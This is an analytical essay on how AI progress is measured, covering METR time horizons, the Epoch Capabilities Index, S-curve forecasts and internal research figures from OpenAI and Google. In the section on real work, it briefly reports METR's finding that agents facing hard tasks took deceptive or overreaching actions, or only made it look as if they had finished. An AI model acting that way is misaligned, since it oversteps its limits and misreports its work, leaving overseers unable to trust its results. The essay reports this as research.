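Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No set of values fits real scores perfectly, so they used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by using WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, as the reference point. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch AI's published index rescales these values to more convenient numbers.

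On the original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The improvement was nearly linear over time. The method did not assume this trend, because it did not use the models' release dates.

The ECI method also agrees fairly well with METR's. Ho and colleagues found that they could predict METR's time horizon, in minutes, from a model's capability C:

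time horizon = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

This accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. Under the formula, an extra 0.19 units doubles the horizon, so a gain of 0.55 units a year doubles it about every four months. Linear growth in these units is therefore exponential growth in the horizon, so people who describe AI progress as "linear" and people who describe it as "exponential" may be looking at the same models.

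Equal steps on the index represent equal differences in capability only if the formula's S-shape is right, so Lewis's objection that AI has no thermometer still partly holds. A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.

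In the latest evidence on the trend, METR found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated 1.9-fold on the company's own version of the index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI's contribution to research had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. Because the finding covers only the field's leader, measured on that company's own scale, it is weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

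It is also hard to reconcile with the time horizons. If capability now grew 1.9 times as fast as the 0.55 units Ho and colleagues found, and their conversion from capability to time horizon still held, horizons would double about every two months instead of every 3.6. The conversion comes from models with horizons of a few hours at most, so it may fail for newer ones. Alternatively, Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals. Both measures indicate that progress hasn't slowed, but how much it has sped up remains unclear.

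### Measures that show slower gains

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures but none on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without access to outside tools. This may be because developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. There was also only about a year of earlier data, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that showed a speed-up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check tasks may not have had the same boost. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured slower doubling without written reasoning, which also suggests that the speed-up is uneven.

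Chatbot preference ratings show the clearest slowdown. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which the gap between two models predicts how often each wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

By one analysis, gains in these ratings fell from about 44 points a quarter in early 2025 to 13 in February 2026. A 44-point lead means users prefer the newer model about 56% of the time, and a 13-point lead means about 52%, which is hard to tell from a tie. But in the same month, METR's estimate for the best model jumped from five hours to 12.

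The two results are compatible because the voters choose the questions. Suppose two models both answer 90% of the questions so well that voters pick between them at random. If the newer model wins every comparison on the other 10%, which are harder, it still wins only 55% overall, a rating lead of 35 points. Being even better on the hard questions would not increase that lead. Ratings have no fixed maximum, but easy questions limit how much higher each new model can rate than the last.

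The ratings also depend on voters recognising the better answer. Someone who asks for a proof and can't follow either answer will probably choose the one that seems clearer or friendlier. The ratings are still good evidence of how much better new chatbots seem to the people who vote on them, and by that measure progress has slowed.

### Why users may notice little

METR's success curve shows roughly how the same progress looks to different people. The figures below use the slope from the earlier example, in which the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

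| Length of task for a person | Success with a 1-hour horizon | Success with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 99.7% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 74% |

Someone who asks for two-minute jobs, such as a short email or a small calculation, would see failures drop from one in 20 to about one in 300. That is a large improvement, but few people keep count of failures that don't happen. For someone who hands over a day's programming, the tool would go from usually failing to usually succeeding. Real chatbots fail for reasons unrelated to the length of a task, so these exact failure rates don't apply to everyday questions.

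Frequent releases also make each step look small. Users who found GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025 were often comparing it with o3, released four months earlier. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 was only 0.14 units better than o3, or about three months of progress at the usual rate, but it was 0.88 units better than GPT-4o, or more than a year and a half of progress. Users who had switched to each new model as it came out already had most of that larger improvement before GPT-5.

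Gallup's respondents may have changed their ratings of AI so little between 2023 and 2026 partly because few of them would ever have given a chatbot eight hours of work.

Users may also see little progress because their tasks are still too hard for the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on its index. An office worker who finds that the newest model still isn't good enough for a real assignment may be right.

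## How analysts tell a slowdown from a plateau

If this year's model improved less than last year's, analysts still can't tell from that whether next year's will improve at all. Performance may be approaching a ceiling, or it may keep rising by smaller amounts each year without reaching one, and the two patterns look alike for the first few years.

### Shrinking gains, with and without a ceiling

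Suppose a capability score starts at zero and rises by 10 points in the first year, and each later year's gain is half the previous year's (5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on). The total approaches 20 but never reaches it. Now suppose each year's gain is 10 divided by the number of the year (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on). These gains also shrink, but their total passes 20 in the fourth year and keeps growing without limit.

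| Year | Gain halves each year | Total | Gain is 10 divided by the year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 18.8 | 2.5 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 19.4 | 2 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 20.0 | 1 | 29.3 |

The two series have the same total after two years. After three they differ by 0.8 points, which is easy to miss if each score is uncertain by a point. Analysts can tell the series apart by the ratio of each gain to the one before, which stays at one half in the first series but rises from one half to two thirds and then three quarters in the second. Detecting that rise takes at least three gains, and more if the measurements are noisy.

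Growth with no upper limit can still be too slow to matter in practice. The second series needs 11 years to reach 30, 31 years to reach 40 and more than 12,000 years to reach 100, so someone planning for the next decade could treat it as a plateau. A real ceiling may not matter either, if it lies above the level AI needs to do the work in question.

A third pattern, a one-off jump followed by a return to the old pace, is easy to mistake for either of these. If yearly gains are 10, 10, 20, 10 and 10, the jump comes in the third year. The gain halves in the fourth, so anyone who compares only those two years will see a sharp slowdown.

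### How the choice of scale changes the answer

If the best model's time horizon went from 4 hours to 8 in one year and from 8 to 14 in the next, its growth would slow in percentage terms, from 100% to 75%, but speed up in hours, from 4 to 6. METR counts doublings, so it would report a slowdown, from one doubling in the first year to about 0.8 in the second. An employer who values the model by the hours of work it can take on might well conclude that progress is speeding up.

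Whether AI progress appears to hit a ceiling can depend on how it is measured. As a model's accuracy per step approaches 100%, its gains in accuracy have to shrink, but the length of task it can finish keeps growing and may do so exponentially. Someone who looks only at accuracy will therefore expect a plateau.

Lewis uses METR's figures to argue that hours can't be literal units of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If hours were literal units of ability, that one upgrade would have added more ability than the whole history of computing before it, which is hard to believe. He doesn't conclude that another scale is the right one, because he thinks the units of any scale that does more than rank models depend on someone's assumptions.

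If he is right, most claims that progress is slowing have no definite meaning, but a ranking of models still supports a few conclusions, the simplest being that progress has stopped. If no new model beats the old ones for two years, progress has plateaued on every scale that ranks the models in the same order, provided the test was still hard enough to show an improvement.

A ranking also allows comparisons of speed over the same stretch of progress. If one company takes 12 months to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5, and another takes eight, the second was faster on any scale. But judging whether AI is slowing requires comparing different stretches, such as the progress made in 2023 and in 2026, and a ranking can't show whether they are the same size.

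Tracking when AI reaches specific milestones avoids part of the problem. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones individually instead of combining them into one number, and comparing sample outputs side by side to show how much a model has improved. A milestone such as "writes a working web browser without help" is either reached by a certain date or not. If it is reached earlier than people forecast, progress has been faster than they expected, whatever the units. The post also suggests looking at use, investment and what people will pay, though it warns that these lag behind capability and are harder to measure.

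Scales are still useful despite these problems. Hours of human work are a reasonable unit for someone deciding which jobs to delegate, and doublings are convenient for comparing growth over several years. But a scale can be unreliable at one end. Fithian found this for METR's scale between two and 30 minutes, and Cotra expects problems at the long end too.

Cotra's reason is that long projects can be divided into shorter pieces. A team can share out a month of programming, though several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. If all long projects are made up of shorter ones, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could keep going on a project of any length. Its time horizon would then rise sharply with little change in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Even if it works only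 partly, a steep rise at the top of METR's scale would be less impressive than it looked.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

The best-developed statistical case for a plateau comes from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons. An S-curve starts out like exponential growth, then slows and levels off at a ceiling:

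h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

- h is the time horizon at date t.
- K is the ceiling.
- r is the growth rate at the start.
- t₀ is the inflection point, when growth in hours stops speeding up and begins to slow.

METR had rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing. Ge and colleagues used a program to fit one to 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, which would mean AI had already entered the second half of its climb.

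The curve fit the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 5 minutes instead of 18. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the same data could support a very different forecast. They did not claim to have proved that a plateau was coming, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

#### Why the recent models decide the fit

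The comparison of errors favours the S-curve because of how each side measured them. Ge and colleagues measured errors in raw time, so predicting 2 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon gives a squared error of 4, while predicting 126 minutes for a model with a 140-minute horizon gives 196. The second error counts 49 times as much as the first, even though the second prediction is off by 10% and the first by 50%. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which makes the first error count about 43 times as much as the second.

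The S-curve therefore depends mostly on the last few models and hardly at all on those from before 2024. Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point: Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With so few points on the upper half of the curve, one more could have changed its shape. METR added an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the preprint's date, but Ge and colleagues used data that end a month before that estimate was added.

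Ge and colleagues also tested the curve on the same models they had fitted it to. A curve with an extra adjustable number can nearly always get closer to the data it was fitted to. They call this a key limitation of their work and point out that METR's exponential has it too.

A better test is whether the percentage growth rate is falling. An S-curve grows at a percentage rate of r × (1 − h/K), where h is the time horizon, K is its ceiling and r is the starting growth rate. At the inflection point h is half of K, so the rate has fallen to half of r and each doubling should be taking about twice as long as at the start. In METR's data, doublings have become faster instead. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and considerably faster among models released since 2024.

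The same expression shows why METR distrusts ceilings estimated from early data. When the best model's time horizon is one hour, an S-curve with a 10-hour ceiling is growing at 90% of its starting rate, and one with a 100-hour ceiling is growing at 99%. An analyst would have to know the doubling time to within 10% to tell the two curves apart, but a change of tasks alone once moved METR's estimate of it by 20%.

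#### Where the ceiling would have been

The forecast is easy to check because the ceiling is twice the curve's value at the inflection point, 6 June. In the data that Ge and colleagues used, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It came out two months after the inflection point, when the curve was higher, so the curve must have been below that horizon on 6 June. That puts the ceiling at less than about four and a half hours. If the curve ran as far above GPT-5 as the reported error allows, the ceiling could be a little over five hours.

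The single S-curve has failed as a forecast. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 3.6 hours and the curve's equivalent ceiling to about seven hours, or eight at most. Claude Opus 4.5 was still below that ceiling, at 5.3 hours. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6, now put at about 12 hours. That was above the ceiling, though the confidence interval reached down to 5.3 hours. By November the best public model had reached 27 hours on tasks chosen to be harder, more than three times the highest ceiling the fit allows.

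### One wave of progress after another

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second, more interesting model, in which ability is the product of two things:

h = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

"Base" stands for what a model can do without reasoning step by step, and "reasoning" for what it gains from being trained to reason that way. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for a model without this training. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and the fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

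On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, but the gains from these were shrinking when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Reasoning then improved quickly, as new techniques tend to, and kept overall capability growing, which is how two S-curves, one starting later than the other, can look like a single exponential.

Growth can look smoothly exponential even if each technique behind it helps only for a while. For example, if each new technique multiplies the time horizon by 10 over two years and then stops helping, and a new one arrives every two years, a graph of the horizon shows a smooth exponential curve. Once new techniques stop arriving, growth ends within two years, with no warning in the earlier data. Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential growth will continue only if developers keep making breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning.

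They also proved a result about techniques that are all available from the start but level off one after another. With three such techniques, ability at first grows exponentially at three times the rate that one would produce alone. The rate falls to roughly twice that of a single technique when the first levels off, then to the single rate when the second does, and growth stops when the third does. An analyst could look for these drops in the growth rate. In METR's data the rate stepped up in 2024, which fits the arrival of a new technique better than the gradual exhaustion of existing ones.

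The two-part model has not failed as clearly as the single curve. Its forecast stays close to METR's old exponential until about 3 July 2026, then bends towards a plateau. Both forecasts were probably too low before that date. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025, and doubling every seven months would take that to five or six hours by July. Even if that estimate is raised by half to allow for METR's change of tasks, it is well below the 12 hours measured in February.

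The model also limits how much the total can rise after that. In June 2026 the reasoning part was at half its ceiling, so it could at most double the total. The base part was past half of its own ceiling, so it could add less than another doubling. Together they could raise the total less than fourfold. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of such a limit, but a slowdown that began in July would barely show in a trend fitted to a year or more of models.

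The base part has fared worse. Pre-training did stall at OpenAI around the date the fit gives, but its models' loss began to fall much faster in 2026. Defenders of the theory can reply that this was the next breakthrough they said growth would need. But if every new source of progress counts as a breakthrough once it has appeared, no amount of further growth could count against the theory. Its supporters could make it testable by saying beforehand what they would accept as a breakthrough.

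Anyone who extends METR's trend line into 2028 assumes that developers will keep finding new ways to improve their models. They have done so for years, which is decent evidence that they will continue, but that evidence is separate from the trend line. Ge and colleagues leave the question of whether they will continue to people who know the technology, because statistics can't answer it.

### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

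It is easy to fit a curve to past data, so a fairer way to compare curves is to test how well they predict results for models left out of the fit. In April 2026 Epoch AI ran this test on four measures: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, the test of unusual machine-learning problems.

It tried eight curves on each measure:

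- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line that may change slope once, at a date the data select
- five curves that bend upwards by different amounts, the steepest of which reaches infinity at a definite date.

Epoch AI tested each curve by simulating real forecasting. It fitted the curve to AI models released up to some date, compared the curve's predictions with the models of the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. For METR's time horizon, the first fit used models released up to January 2024. A curve that is too flexible predicts poorly because it fits chance patterns in the old data that don't recur in the new.

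On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. A year that includes the jump will make the following year look slow, but the steeper line means the underlying pace rose as well.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI repeated the comparison using daily values taken from straight lines drawn between each record-setting model and the next. The main result held. It also left out single models or blocks of dates to see whether the best fit changed. Several of the upward-bending curves fit nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI is confident that progress sped up but not about the exact rate.

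The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code. There a single straight line predicted best.

#### What the contest could not find

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compares eight curves, six of which can only run straight or bend upwards. The other two could have shown a slower pace after a break but didn't, which is good evidence against a slowdown up to April 2026. But none of the eight levels off at a ceiling, so the comparison didn't test for an S-curve. The paper therefore answers whether progress has accelerated, but not the question that Ge and colleagues raised.

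The winning pair of lines also benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI drew up the list after reasoning models had appeared, and knew that they might deserve a separate line. Nobody could have drawn that second line in early 2024. The comparison shows that the pace changed with reasoning models, but this method wouldn't have predicted that change and won't predict the next one.

Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be confined to fields like programming and mathematics. Lewis doubts that the 2024 acceleration was real at all. People design benchmarks to distinguish between existing models, and the many new ones since 2024 mostly test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the tests shifted towards the new models' strengths, scores would have risen faster even if general ability was not growing any faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon might then agree because this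 shift distorted both.

This fits the WeirdML result, since that measure uses a single benchmark throughout. Lewis considers his evidence far from conclusive, and the explanation covers less of what has happened since. A shift in the tests might change the slope of a graph, but it can't explain how AI solved open problems in mathematics. But developers targeted mathematics, so those results don't show that progress sped up everywhere else too.

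### Forecasts with dates

Forecasts can't benefit from hindsight, and those that give a number and a date can be proved wrong. Only a few such forecasts about AI capability are old enough to check.

#### Cotra's two estimates for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case the faster growth of the previous two years was real. Forecasts by METR's staff a few weeks earlier were also roughly 20 hours, which at least one reader thought was far above the trend.

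Cotra raised her estimate to more than 100 hours in early March because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, only one doubling short of 24, with ten months left in the year. Agents had also written a browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) from precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months.

METR's November figure of 27 hours was measured on different tasks, but it falls well within her original range. In March she had also predicted that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to keep up, and METR did find capabilities harder to measure.

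Her revision illustrates how little analysts can learn from one new model. The interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours, which was METR's estimate for its predecessor, so the test alone could not rule out that nothing had changed. Suppose two models come out six months apart and each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If the true horizon doubled twice in that time, the measured change could be anything from no growth to four doublings. Analysts who announced a slowdown after one disappointing release would also be reading too much into a single result.

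#### A slowdown forecast for 2026 or 2027

In February 2026 another forecaster predicted that the pace would ease that year or the next. The forecaster reasoned that reinforcement learning at first used only a tiny part of the computing power that went into a model, so companies could multiply it many times without adding much to the total bill. Once it makes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

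If a company devotes 1% of a fixed budget to reinforcement learning, it can increase that share fiftyfold before it reaches half the budget, and can then at most double it. The forecaster therefore expected the doubling time, which had fallen to about three and a half months, to return to seven months by 2027.

The predicted slowdown has not happened yet. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is almost exactly the pace that the forecaster expected to fade. The raw time-horizon estimates of 12 hours in February and 27 hours in November would fit the prediction much better, but METR changed its tasks in between. The forecast still has a year to run, and it deserves some credit for giving a cause that people can check. If reinforcement learning now takes a large share of training budgets and the horizon still doubles every four months, either the reasoning was wrong or something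 else is now driving the growth.

If progress returned to the old pace, the gain from the faster period would also remain. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about 11-fold if it doubles every three and a half. After two years at the faster pace, it is roughly 11 times as long as it would have been at the slower one. A user in 2028 would therefore be better off than under the old trend, even after an undisputed slowdown.

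#### Forecasts that are still open

Ho and colleagues extended the straight line on their capability scale to October 2028 and got a score of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted that score to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the extrapolation naive and accept that progress might slow before then.

If the score rises by 0.55 units a year and reaches 4.4 in October 2028, it should be about 3.35 in November 2026. The forecast's own formula converts that into a time horizon of 40 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is a little over half a doubling short, or about two months late at the forecast's assumed pace. Given how uncertain the conversion is for long tasks, the forecast is holding up well, and progress has not plateaued so far.

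The verdict on a forecast can also depend on what people compare it with. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI speeding up its own development until it far surpasses people. In November 2026, Mowshowitz judged events to be several months ahead of the scenario, because METR had found progress at Anthropic running at about twice its earlier rate. Less than two weeks later, Naam judged the scenario far too optimistic about AI, because the task lengths it implied were 111 times those that OpenAI had measured on its own work at 80% success. These verdicts don't contradict each other, since Mowshowitz was looking at the speed of progress in one company and Naam at the length of real tasks in another. Forecasters therefore need to specify what they are measuring as well as the date.

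### Five questions to ask about a claim of slowing

The slowdown in chatbot ratings is a good test case. Quarterly gains fell from about 44 points in early 2025 to 13 in February 2026.

- Which measure is it? These ratings record which answer voters prefer, so a slowdown in them says little about day-long programming jobs. The reverse is true as well. METR's time horizon kept doubling while, as Newsroom America reported, models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.
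- Which scale does it use? A rating point has a fixed meaning, since it stands for a change in the odds of winning a vote. The slowdown is therefore real on that scale, but the odds of winning a vote are not the same thing as ability.
- How many data points are there, and how uncertain are they? Two quarters can't separate a lasting decline from the end of a one-off jump, so the quarters between them matter. Wide intervals are common even in careful work. On its first set of tasks, the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and longer tasks brought that down only to 2.3 times, as METR (2026) reported.
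- What happened to the inputs? If gains shrink because a company has cut its spending or moved its effort elsewhere, they can recover when it changes its mind. If they shrink while money, computing power and researchers keep growing as before, a ceiling becomes more likely. Many developers spent this period on agents that carry out long tasks, so the ratings may partly show where they stopped trying.
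- What does the claim predict? Gains in early 2026 were about 30% of what they had been a year earlier. If the ratings are approaching a ceiling at that rate, the gain in early 2027 should be about four points a quarter. If it is still around 13, the ratings have slowed down without reaching a plateau.

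## What AI does in real work inside the companies that build it

Since September, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well AI does in their own research, and METR has studied Anthropic from inside the company. On METR's tests, the best public models succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person more than three working days. In the companies' own work, AI is reliable only on far shorter tasks, but OpenAI and METR think it is speeding up research.

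### Why test results may not carry over

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmark tasks are usually well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Much real work is none of these. For example, a researcher might ask an agent why a training run is going worse than last week's. The cause could be the data, the code, a faulty chip or chance. The agent has to decide where to look and when to stop, and nobody has an answer key to check its report against.

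METR saw this difference when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early this year. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify. In the MirrorCode benchmark, for example, they recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its code. The agents were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating what an opponent would do.

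Real work can also make AI look better than it is. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to make it look as if they had. METR's staff look for cheating in their tests, but a busy researcher may accept an agent's work without checking it.

### OpenAI's and Google's own figures

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) describes how the company measures success on real tasks. An AI classifier sorts researchers' requests to coding agents by how long a person would have needed to complete them, then judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out requests whose outcome is uncertain, which could raise or lower the reported success rate.

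AI's success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

OpenAI's researchers have taken up agents quickly. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running as a workday. An agent may produce much more or much less in that time than a person would. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. However, Fortune (2026) reported that a few people were comfortable running many agents, while most used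 them sparingly and hesitantly.

On 18 November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". The phrase means that AI's abilities are uneven, so a model can do well at one task and badly at another that seems no harder to a person. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents now completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

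The second figure doesn't fit a simple division between verifiable work and judgement. A computer can test code, but being easy to check evidently isn't enough to make a task easy for AI. Code that serves a company's models also has to work with a large existing system, which an agent may know less well than the engineers do.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A model that can do some tasks of that length could still fail more than half of much shorter ones.

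*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its newest large model, reaches a more modest conclusion, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. The finding covers the whole process, so there could still be large savings on particular steps.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

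Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* made the strongest use of these data. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compared them with how long a task AI could do inside OpenAI and Google. The Google figure came from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

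Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

METR's measurements support the ratio of 33 better than the ratio of 133. Its longest time horizon for a public model in November was 27 hours at 50% success. Its 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long, which implies a little over five hours at 80% success. That is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's 33. The 26.7 hours he calculated for September is about five times what METR's later measurement implies, so the conversion from index scores probably exaggerates what the newest models can do, even on benchmarks.

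The gap between benchmarks and real work is also smaller at a lower standard of success. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is about 13 times as long. Benchmarks are a very poor guide for someone who needs work done right four times out of five, but they are less misleading about which tasks are worth trying.

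Some of the remaining gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and newcomers to its own software took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of OpenAI's own researchers would need, an hour on its scale equals several hours on METR's. This difference could account for much of a 33-fold gap, even if AI is no worse at real work than at tests.

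### Three objections to the comparison

Naam's article discusses three objections from critics, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right measure. This objection matters for the 133-fold figure, because the conversion comes from older models with much shorter horizons, but it matters little for the 33-fold figure, because METR's direct measurement gives nearly the same ratio without the index.

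Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two would understate what the best AI can do. Naam has hardly any data from Anthropic, and criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI. His figures do allow a rough check, however. The horizon he calculated for the best model was about four times as long as for OpenAI's. If Anthropic's models also managed real tasks four times as long as OpenAI's do, their 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes. Anthropic's lead would have to be much larger in real work than on benchmarks to close the gap.

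The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. METR can usually show that its tasks are possible, because a person has done them. But a researcher may ask an agent for something nobody could do, such as speeding up a program that is already as fast as it can be. If that counts as a failure in the records, the success rate can never reach 100%, however good the AI is.

Even a small share of impossible tasks has a large effect at 80% success. The table assumes that the same share of tasks is impossible at every task length and that success on the rest follows METR's usual curve.

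| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |

If 20% of the requests were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon. If 19% were impossible, that alone could produce Naam's 33-fold gap. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the share, and 19% seems high, but if 10% were impossible, removing those requests would be enough to double the 80% horizon.

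Impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap, because they barely affect the 50% horizon, where a factor of about 13 remains. Employers also need an assistant to notice and report when a request can't be met, so spending the afternoon trying, or pretending to have succeeded, is a real failure. Naam is therefore right that benchmarks overstate how dependable AI is in real work, though the exact factor of 33 depends too much on definitions to base a forecast on.

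### Is the gap widening?

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. At METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success would have slightly more than doubled between June and October, but it grew much more slowly.

For a long-run forecast, the growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. The gap, a factor of 33, is about five doublings. If AI's ability in real work doubles as fast as it does on METR's tests, it will reach today's benchmark level in a year and a half. If each doubling takes twice as long, that will take three years, and by then AI's benchmark performance will be much further ahead.

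Four months of data from one company is limited evidence. OpenAI's researchers also gave agents higher-level and longer work over time, according to *The view inside OpenAI*. When an agent gets better at tidy two-hour tasks, its users may start giving it messy ones that also take two hours, so the success rate for two-hour tasks stays flat while the agent improves. OpenAI could test this by giving each new model the same sample of old requests. Until a company does that, slow growth in its internal horizon is a reason to doubt that METR's trend holds in real work, but weaker evidence that progress has slowed.

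### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update included tasks with no clear right answer, such as designing new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful, while METR itself rated newer models as "borderline above the bar". Both may be right, because a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth a researcher's time.

Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

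Anthropic has published a similar result about choosing what to research. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety studies, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong views. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be as low as 50% or as high as 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing.

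Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that many people confuse AI being worse at judgement now with AI failing to improve at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. In one test he cites, models and experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any tasks in March, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

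Todd thinks research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. His evidence suggests that AI's progress is unlikely to stay limited to verifiable work and never extend to open-ended work. But his test of philosophical judgement is itself verifiable, because it uses experts' scores as an answer key. A model could learn to predict how experts will rate an argument without being able to produce a good argument itself.

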